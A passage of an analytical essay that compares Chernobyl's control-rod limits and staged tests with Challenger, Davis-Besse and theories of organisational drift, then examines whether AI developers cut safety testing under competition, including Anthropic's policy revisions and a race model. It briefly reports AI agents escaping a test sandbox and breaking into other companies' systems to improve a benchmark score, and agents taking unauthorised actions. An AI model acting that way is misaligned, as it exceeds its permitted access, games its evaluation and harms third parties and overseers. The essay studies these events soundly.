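| Faster shutdown system | 1976 | Not built | Installed in all RBMKs |
| Short rods move in on AZ-5 | 1977 | Not done at Unit 4 or most others | Included in the programme of remedies |
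| Rods with no water below the displacer | 1983 | Not made | New rods installed |
| Limit on fully withdrawn rods | 1983 | Not in the operating rules | All rods from above kept at least 1.2 m in |

The IAEA says that the chief designer promised design changes and made none, that nobody imposed the restriction on rods, and that "apparently the matter was forgotten". This is harder to excuse because the Operating Procedures in force at Unit 4 were dated 1984, the year of Cherkashov's letter.

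Responsibility was also divided. The letter announced proposals but did not order the plants to do anything. According to the commission, the plants needed clearance for important decisions from the chief designer, the scientific manager, Gidroproekt and the regulator, and of these four only the regulator bore any responsibility for the decisions. Bryukhanov could have warned his operators without anyone's permission, but there is no record of what he did with the letter.

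On 28 December 1984, a government science council approved proposals to bring existing RBMKs partly into line with the safety regulations, but the experts behind the proposals overlooked some characteristics that later played an important part in the accident. The commission does not say whether the control rods were among those characteristics.

For anyone designing a staged procedure, the events of December 1983 matter more than the later forgetfulness. The startup tests found a fault in the emergency system before the reactor entered service, but the next stage could begin anyway. The safety regulations required designers to list any departures from the rules and get the regulator's permission, but only at the technical design stage, which for Unit 4 had ended in 1975. The designers had listed none. The engineers who ran the startup tests could recommend changes, but neither inquiry mentions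 any rule that required those changes before power was raised.

A simple condition could have barred operation at power until engineers had reset the upper stops to keep the rods 1.2 m inside the core. Instead, Unit 4 entered service with both the faulty rods and the unproven turbine rundown. The plant repeatedly returned to the rundown in later years, but nobody seems to have kept asking about the rods.

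## What makes a limit hold when work is late?

The Soviet Union kept its other RBMKs running after the accident. Over the next few years, engineers introduced new instructions and equipment so that a crew who repeated the mistakes of 26 April would not destroy another reactor. The table draws on the IAEA, the two Soviet inquiry reports it printed, and the World Nuclear Association.

| Subject | Before | After | Kind of change |
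|---|---|---|---|
| ORM that requires a shutdown | 15 rods | 30 rods | Instruction |
| ORM in steady running | 26 to 30 rods | 43 to 48 rods | Instruction, made practicable by richer fuel |
| Calculating the ORM | Every 15 minutes, on a distant computer | Every 5 minutes, with the number displayed in the control room | Equipment that supports an instruction |
| Steady running at low power | No minimum | At least 700 MW(th) | Instruction |
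| Four main pumps (presumably all those on one side) below 700 MW(th) | Allowed | Forbidden | Instruction |
| Bypassing emergency protection | Staff could connect a wire between terminals | Two keys, and a ban while the reactor is at power | Both |
| Fixed absorbers | One left in Unit 4 | 80 to 90 | Equipment |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2% | 2.4% | Equipment |
| Control rods | Water below the displacer | No water below it | Equipment |
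| Time to insert the rods fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds | Equipment |
| Separate fast shutdown system | None | 24 extra rods, acting in under 2.5 seconds | Equipment |

The new instructions forbid much of what the staff of Unit 4 did, but a crew running late could still break them. The two keys make it harder for one person to carry out a bypass alone, but they would do less to stop a whole shift that agreed to go on. The rules at the time allowed most of the bypassing at Unit 4 anyway.

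The new equipment still protects the reactor after a crew has broken the rules. With the absorbers and the higher ORM, a total loss of water would add about 1β of reactivity instead of about 5β. The fast system removes more than 2β, so the net change is about −1β and the chain reaction dies out. Both figures are based on measurements. The Abagyan group published measured void coefficients for the RBMKs then in operation, and Kubarev (1993) reported further measurements after the plants had installed 80 absorbers. Engineers tested the fast system at Leningrad and Ignalina in 1987 and 1988.

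Raising the ORM limit hardly changed how far above it operators normally run the reactor, which was 11 to 15 rods before and is 13 to 18 now. But the new limit is much further from danger. Kopchinsky estimated that the old rods could add reactivity with an ORM as high as 18, which was above the old limit and is 12 below the new one.

The Soviet list of remedies included an instrument that would shut the reactor down automatically when the operating reactivity margin (ORM) reached its limit. The IAEA's 1992 summary of completed changes mentions the ORM display but no automatic shutdown, so the operators may still have had to act on the reading themselves.

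Seven RBMKs were still running in April 2026, all in Russia and all with safety upgrades, according to *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later* (Hinderstein, 2026).

Soviet scientists eventually drew a general conclusion from these repairs. A. K. Kalugin wrote in the magazine *Priroda* in 1990 that the most important lesson of Chernobyl was that "the safety of nuclear power plants cannot be based on instructions". He wanted reactors to shut down automatically whenever an important quantity passed its limit, and designers to prevent people from deliberately switching that protection off. The Shteynberg commission agreed, but added that the RBMK's instructions had hardly been correct. Chernobyl is therefore a poor test of whether good instructions would have been enough.

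Automatic protection can respond to a falling ORM, but not to a shift chief who has only just read the programme or to a second job on the same turbine. People have to decide whether to begin a test in those circumstances.

### Safety culture

The IAEA's advisory group coined the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on Chernobyl and devoted a report, INSAG-4, to it in 1991. The term covers the attitudes and practices that make safety an organisation's first priority. The group held that managers do most to create these attitudes and practices, and it applied the idea to designers, builders and regulators as well as operators.

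The Shteynberg commission wrote that training should explain why each limit exists and what could happen if someone breaks it. That advice applies directly to the ORM, since the operators knew the number 15 but had learned the wrong reason for it.

Safety culture is a weaker explanation of the accident because it can easily become circular. The IAEA pointed to the long disconnection of the emergency cooling as a sign of poor safety culture, then concluded that poor safety culture had led to the accident. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the culture of many plants first and then see which ones later had accidents. The concept also doesn't help a shift chief decide what to do at half past midnight when the power has collapsed. More detailed rules are meant to provide that guidance.

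### Rules for unusual tests

The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) requires written procedures for all activities important to safety, and a policy that puts safety ahead of production demands and project schedules. The agency's *Conduct of Operations at Nuclear Power Plants* (2022) gives more specific advice. The IAEA has also circulated a draft revision of the requirements. Several provisions in these documents are directly relevant to the night of 26 April.

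Under the draft, a plant that wants to run a test not covered by its normal procedures must carry out a specific safety review, write a special procedure and submit it to the regulator for approval. Soviet national rules had not required such approval.

Under the guide, the shift supervisor should hold a briefing before any complex or infrequent task, and the operators should not begin if they do not then feel confident that they can do it safely. Procedures should contain "hold points", steps at which someone independently checks the work. Shifts should not change over while the plant is going through a major change of state, but Akimov's shift took over while the power was coming down. Nobody should do non-routine work in the control room during a handover.

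When something unexpected happens, operators should stop and ask for advice. They should be able to reduce power or shut down without fear of blame. If they do not have time to understand the situation, they should put the plant in "a known safe condition". This rule would have decided what to do at 00:28, but it assumes that such a condition exists. Unit 4 may not have had one by then, so even a good rule about stopping would have needed better equipment to work.

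The shift supervisor should closely oversee infrequent tests, while a separate safety engineer or technical adviser watches the plant independently. Nobody in the control room on 26 April had that independent role. Dyatlov had helped to plan the test, was supervising it, and approved the change to 200 MW(th). Under the draft, staff who meet unexpected conditions would have to base such a decision on a risk assessment, record the decision and have it reviewed. If they had to operate outside the plant's limits, they would need formal instructions, based on a safety analysis, that covered how and when to return within those limits.

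American plants classify such work as "infrequently performed tests or evolutions". Lochbaum (2016), in *Problems with “Infrequently Performed Tests” at Nuclear Plants*, explains that workers stay skilled at daily or weekly tasks through habit, but may forget the steps of a rare task or not know that they have changed. In 1991 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations recommended that plants put a senior manager in charge of each such test and write into its procedure, in advance, when to end it.

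Under federal regulation 50.59, a plant may run a test that its safety report does not describe if its own evaluation finds that the test meets none of eight conditions, such as causing more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents. If the test meets any of them, the plant needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

This spares the regulator from reviewing every small test, but it leaves the first judgement to the people who want to run the test. At Chernobyl, the plant made that judgement when it classed the rundown as an electrical test. The IAEA's draft has a similar loophole, because staff could argue that existing procedures already cover a test they have run three times before.

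### Challenger

Three months before Chernobyl, NASA launched the shuttle *Challenger* after a much more elaborate review than the rundown test had received. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's two booster rockets. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a very cold night forecast in Florida, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended to NASA managers in a telephone conference that they not launch with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C). That was the seal temperature on the coldest launch so far, when hot gas had leaked past a seal.

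NASA's managers attacked the evidence. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. One senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to drop the limit, and before midnight the company sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. *Challenger* lifted off at 11:38 the next morning, when the air temperature was 36°F (2°C). A booster joint leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

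The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by William Rogers, found in its June 1986 report that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, and against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also said that NASA could not sustain its flight schedule. The agency was aiming for 24 flights a year but had managed nine in 1985, and this launch had already been delayed several times. The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch.

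The engineers' evidence was stronger than it looked that night. Their charts concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and one of those flights was in warm weather, so the link with cold seemed weak. The Rogers commission included the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

Suppose that temperature had made no difference, and that the seven damaged flights were scattered at random among the 24. The chance that all four of the coldest would be among them is:

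(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

That is about one in 300. Nobody made this calculation during the conference, though the numbers were available.

Thiokol's engineers could explain their limit, but it was only a few hours old, and one NASA manager objected that the company was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. The 15-rod limit at Chernobyl, by contrast, was long established but poorly explained.

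They later testified that they normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening they had to show that it was unsafe. When the burden of proof is reversed in this way, inconclusive evidence is no longer enough to stop a launch.

### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse case is a harder test of the rules, because the limit was a date that an established regulator had set for clear reasons. Davis-Besse is a pressurised-water reactor in Ohio, then operated by a subsidiary of FirstEnergy. In 2001, inspectors at another American plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles, the tubes through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. That August, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December.

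FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown, planned for spring 2002. The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of 2001, but in late November they dropped it and accepted a compromise that let the plant run until 16 February 2002. The inspection and repairs that followed exposed a cavity in the vessel's lid in early March. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through about 17 cm of steel, leaving less than a centimetre of stainless-steel lining to hold in water at around 150 times atmospheric pressure.

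The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the staff had let the plant keep running largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. The report also found that the agency had informally come to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. This reversed the burden of proof, as had happened at Thiokol. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the criticism and defended the decision as a proper judgement of risk.

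The acid had been corroding the lid for years, so the 47-day postponement of the deadline did not create the cavity. During those years, workers repeatedly saw boric acid deposits on the lid, and managers put off cutting openings that would have made it easier to clean and inspect. In its investigation, completed in 2002, the company blamed a focus on production combined with doing the minimum that the regulations required. The evidence for production pressure is much more direct here than for the night of 26 April at Chernobyl.

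The NRC also based its decision on poor information. In 2006 the operating company accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency about earlier inspections, and it agreed to pay $28 million. An independent regulator can refuse to move a date, but it depends on the plant's operator for much of its information.

In one respect the rules did work at Davis-Besse. The NRC shortened the delay that the company wanted, the inspection took place, and the lining held until then. At Chernobyl, nobody outside the control room had the chance to insist on even a partial concession. After the accident, the IAEA stressed the need for a strong and independent regulator. Davis-Besse suggests that such a regulator is necessary but does not remove the pressure. Regulators can also be weakened. Hinderstein warned in 2026 that the Trump administration was trying to weaken American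 nuclear regulation, and that a rush to build new reactors could repeat old mistakes.

### Vaughan and the normalisation of deviance

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the idea that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she argued that they had followed the agency's rules, and that the rules had come to accept damaged seals. She called this the "normalisation of deviance" and traced a sequence that recurred over several years:

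1. A flight returned with a sign of danger, such as a scorched O-ring.
2. Engineers officially recognised that the risk had increased.
3. They studied the evidence and found a reason to think the joint would still work.
4. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the next shuttle flew.

Each successful flight then seemed to justify the last decision more than it really did. If each launch had a 12% chance of disaster, 24 launches in a row would still succeed about one time in 20 (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05). Earlier flights also provide little evidence about conditions outside their range, such as a much colder morning.

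At Chernobyl, Vaughan's theory fits the designers better than the operators. Engineers found in 1983 that the rods could add reactivity, and the Kurchatov Institute formally recognised the danger. Cherkashov then wrote in a letter that the effect was known and gave a reason why it had caused no trouble, and the reactors kept running. These events match almost all of Vaughan's sequence. Kazachkov's remark that the staff often had too few rods inserted "but nothing happened" matches only part of it, because the operators had no sign of danger to explain away. Nobody had shown them what a low ORM did to the emergency system.

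The theory doesn't explain the choice of 200 MW(th) very well. A few people improvised that decision, and there is no record of earlier rundown tests at progressively lower powers that would have made it seem normal.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power. Thiokol's engineers had not come to accept a launch in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. His objection fits that evening well, but it does not explain why many of the same engineers had agreed for years that the joint was safe to fly. Organisations also accept small anomalies all the time, mostly without disaster, so a theory built from one disaster cannot show how often normalisation leads to others. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 found a similar pattern with foam that broke off the fuel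 tank, but in the same agency.

### Rasmussen and the drift towards the boundary

Pressure is central to the model that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen set out in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described work as movement within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and an accident happens beyond the third. Managers cut costs to keep away from the first boundary, and workers save effort to keep away from the second. Both tend to move work towards the third.

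People usually cannot see that third boundary. In a plant with several layers of protection, breaking one rule has no visible effect as long as the other layers hold. Someone else's actions may also move the boundary. Rasmussen therefore doubted that campaigns for stricter obedience would last, and proposed making the boundary visible and teaching people how to work near it. The ORM display in the refitted RBMKs is one such remedy.

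His model explains two things at Chernobyl that have little to do with haste. The push to get more energy from the fuel moved the boundary closer to the operators without their doing anything. Tregub was also unwilling to reopen the emergency cooling valves during the wait, a clear example of saving effort.

Rasmussen named Chernobyl among the accidents that he attributed to pressure for cost-effectiveness in an aggressive, competitive environment. This is hard to accept as it stands, because Soviet plants had no commercial rivals and abandoning the rundown test would not have reduced electricity output. His model explains the condition of the reactor on 25 April better than the decision to continue after the power collapsed.

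The evidence for a gradual drift is also weak. The Leningrad crew had already run well below 15 rods in 1975, so the low margin at Chernobyl 11 years later could have been an old habit rather than the end of a long decline. Rasmussen's boundaries have no units, so an investigator can always draw them after an accident to put the accident just outside. To test the model, researchers would have to define the boundary in advance and measure whether work moved towards that boundary as costs or workloads rose.

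## Do AI developers shorten or drop staged procedures under competitive pressure?

Since 2023, several AI companies have defined boundaries of this kind in advance by publishing safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities that a future model might have and the safeguards it would then need. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. A framework works as a staged procedure because training or release is supposed to continue only after the tests are done and the safeguards are ready.

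Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In its original form, from September 2023, it worked roughly like this:

1. The company names a threshold, such as a model that could seriously help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon.
2. It tests new models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
3. If one has, the company applies a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
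4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company waits.

PC Gamer quotes the original wording of the last step, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked at least once. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better filters, and it applied ASL-3 safeguards to some models in May 2025. But the company found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

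### Less time for testing

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week. A year earlier the company had promised the White House to test new models before releasing them. Employees told the paper that managers had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It launched the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing is consistent with competition having set the date, but does not prove it.

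The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to test its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

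In the summer of 2026, some outside evaluators were still complaining that they had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often share one connection to the model with a usage cap, so they run out of access before they can finish a large evaluation. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, attributed these problems to the voluntary nature of the access companies give testers. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

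Testing can take fewer days without getting worse, because a program can do in an hour what once took a person a week. OpenAI's explanation is therefore reasonable for automated tests. It is less convincing for work that machines can't speed up much, such as laboratory trials, and it doesn't address the caps on some testers' access. Testers have an interest in complaining, since they would like more time and access, but different people made similar complaints in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

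More time just before release might also come too late to prevent some harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argued that a model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI had just had a case of harm during testing. In July 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. A longer wait before public release would not have prevented the break-ins.

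### Models released before their safety documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google and other companies had promised to be open about how they applied their safety frameworks. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the promise.

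OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the safety report, or "system card", that usually came with its models. The company said it left the report out because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence.

In both cases the company avoided a step by classifying the release as a kind that, in its view, did not require it, much as the managers at Chernobyl had classed the rundown test as electrical. The classifications may have been right. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, and a company can publish a document late without having skipped a test. But for three weeks people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro while outsiders could not check what Google had tested. Neither case provides much direct evidence about competition, since a company with no rivals might also be slow to publish its documentation.

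### Clauses that allow a company to follow its rivals

Some AI developers' frameworks include a clause on when the company may lower its own requirements. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have actually changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer.

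Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote, and Williams and Freund trace how it broadened. The first version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless and clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, required only that a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate.

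The reasoning behind both clauses is that one company's restraint does little good if a less careful company reaches the same capabilities anyway. That is true of some risks. If two models can help make a weapon, blocking one leaves the other available. The argument is weaker for risks that come from the model itself, because a second badly controlled system adds a second chance of an accident.

A company that uses such a clause has to judge how much risk it would add to what already exists. Williams and Freund point out that this gives the company an incentive to call the added risk small even when it isn't. The company also has to judge its rival's safeguards, most of which it can't see. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival should slow a general weakening of safeguards, but only if companies can compare them fairly accurately.

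### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version, without the commitment to pause. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. At higher levels, the old policy had required security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, but this is now a recommendation to the industry.

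Anthropic also moved one of the thresholds. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has no threshold at that point. In the July 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met when a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or when AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. A model could replace a junior researcher long before it could replace the whole staff, and the company would no longer have to make the written case at that earlier point, though its regular risk reports may cover some of the same ground.

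This is the clearest of the four cases because Anthropic gave competition as one of its reasons for the revision. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider that cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

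Anthropic also said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that the US government had become less interested in safety rules, and that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required at higher levels. Meeting the strongest security standard described by RAND, an American research institute, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

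Anthropic also wrote in the policy that the situation it feared, a pause by one developer while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the commitment because of pressure it expected, before the rule had forced it to pause. Changing the rule early was more orderly than changing a limit in the middle of a test, and it gave outsiders a chance to object, but it also means nobody will find out whether the company would have kept the commitment.

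Many critics called the revision a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the change, describes outsiders who concluded that safety commitments from AI companies were worth nothing. Anthropic's supporters could answer that the footnote had always made the commitment conditional. Williams and Freund accept this but say the company gave the impression that the commitment was binding and did not correct people who believed it.

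Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to agree with most of it. They thought Anthropic could keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why, and they preferred the last option. They also report an argument that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

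This is a fair argument about one company's choices, but a company that drops every commitment it would not keep under pressure will be left with only limits that require little sacrifice. Williams and Freund themselves worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

Anthropic did add a regular report on the risks of its models, including those it uses only internally, which it now publishes every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances, so the company still mostly assesses itself.

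A conditional commitment to delay also remains in an appendix. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### The delays of 2026

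Developers also slowed down several times in 2026, which suggests that competitive pressure does not always prevail. In the spring, Anthropic withheld its most powerful model from the public, although The Next Web notes that the company later released it. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the July break-in that the company had been forced to pause model training.

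Anthropic had its own incidents that summer, when its agents took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company suspended some of those tests. For several weeks it also stopped the riskier exercises in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Most of this work had resumed by September.

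All of those training pauses followed incidents. The delay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November is better evidence of a limit working in advance, because he said that no incident had prompted it. In the announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he explains that the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) than it then had. It therefore postponed the next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects.

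Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for all frontier developers. He called the wait "a control rod", meant to slow a loop in which each model helps to build a better one.

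The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already built a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland (2026) used the group's modelling in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate what the measures would achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the waiting periods through the group's latest model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

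| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

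The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A wait after every new model has more effect because the lost time adds up over several generations, but staff can still continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of results agree well, but they are not independent, because both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland also thought the figure of 2 to 3 days was a slight underestimate.

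Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is hard to reconcile with Lifland's estimate, because if the delay hardly slows Anthropic's progress, it should not weaken the company's position much either. Both could be right, though, since a company can lose six weeks of sales from its next product while its research barely slows.

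The estimate also leaves out the stated purpose of the delay. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment before training began. If that work succeeds, the model will be safer even if it arrives only a few days later. January will be a better test than November was, because if the work is unfinished then, the company will have to decide whether to start training on schedule.

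Most critics thought the measures were too small. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he wrote that Amodei was offering to slow down to 85. Lifland welcomed the waiting periods but wanted a pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have used the time to refine them anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers was a real sacrifice.

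Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a more basic objection to the summer's pauses, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. A company that delays voluntarily also decides how long the delay lasts, and nobody outside can require a longer one. The same objection applies to the November delay, although Anthropic has since let outside evaluators work inside the company.

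### Is competition the reason?

People inside AI companies say that competition makes it hard to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July open letter signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, warns of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives".

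Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were racing towards systems they might not be able to control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but believed the company was trying its best.

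These statements carry some weight, because the speakers know the work and several of them are criticising their own employers. But blaming competition is also convenient for a company, because it shifts responsibility to its rivals or the government. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken state proposals for compulsory audits, but a company that really felt trapped by competition should welcome rules that bind everyone, unless it objects to the details of a particular bill. While some officials push for such rules, others oppose slowing down. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

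General statements about pressure also do not show why a particular test was short. A launch date, a shortage of staff, better automation or optimism could each explain it. Anthropic's revision is the exception, because the company named competition as a reason. For the shortened tests, the most useful evidence would be the planned and actual testing time for each model, compared with the dates of rivals' launches. Competition would be the likely cause if testing shrank mainly when a rival was about to release something, while automation would be a better explanation if it shrank steadily for every model.

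It is even harder to tell whether the shortened tests and late documents did any harm. No report of them links an injury, an attack or an escape to the lost time. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a safety test, but accounts of it do not attribute it to an earlier test being shortened. This is weak evidence that no harm was done, because a shortened test can make an accident more likely without causing one for years. When something does go wrong, it may be impossible to tell whether another two weeks of testing would have found the problem.

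### A model of the race

Researchers can study some of this behaviour without knowing anyone's motives. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how much care rational developers would take if being first mattered enough.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

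A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The value of μ sets how much skill matters compared with taking risks. A team that abandons all its precautions gains one point. If μ is 1.5, that point equals two thirds of the whole range of skill, so recklessness can easily decide the race. If μ is 8, it equals only an eighth of that range.

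Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team reduce its safety by a small amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win is worth the difference, se. The gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The loss is ε/n.

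The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives:

s = μ/(en)

If s exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, s is 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. With five teams, s falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Each of the five has less to lose from skipping precautions, because it probably would not have won anyway.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. If all the capabilities are public, what matters is how far the leader is ahead. A leader with a lead of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, because with any more caution the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for e = 1:

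| What the teams know | μ = 1.5, two teams | μ = 1.5, five teams | μ = 8, two teams | μ = 8, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 75% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 12% | 27% |

Adding competitors usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

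Knowledge also increases the risk, because teams without it can't tell that they are behind or that a rival is close. However, once teams know their own capabilities, keeping them secret from rivals is not always safer. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is zero if neither team knows anything, 56% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

The model covers only knowledge of capabilities, so it isn't a general argument against the openness that Amodei and many critics of AI companies want. Evaluators who check whether a company is following its safety procedures supply a different kind of knowledge, which rivals would need before they could agree to slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues suggested such agreements as a way out of the race, along with joint projects and merging teams.

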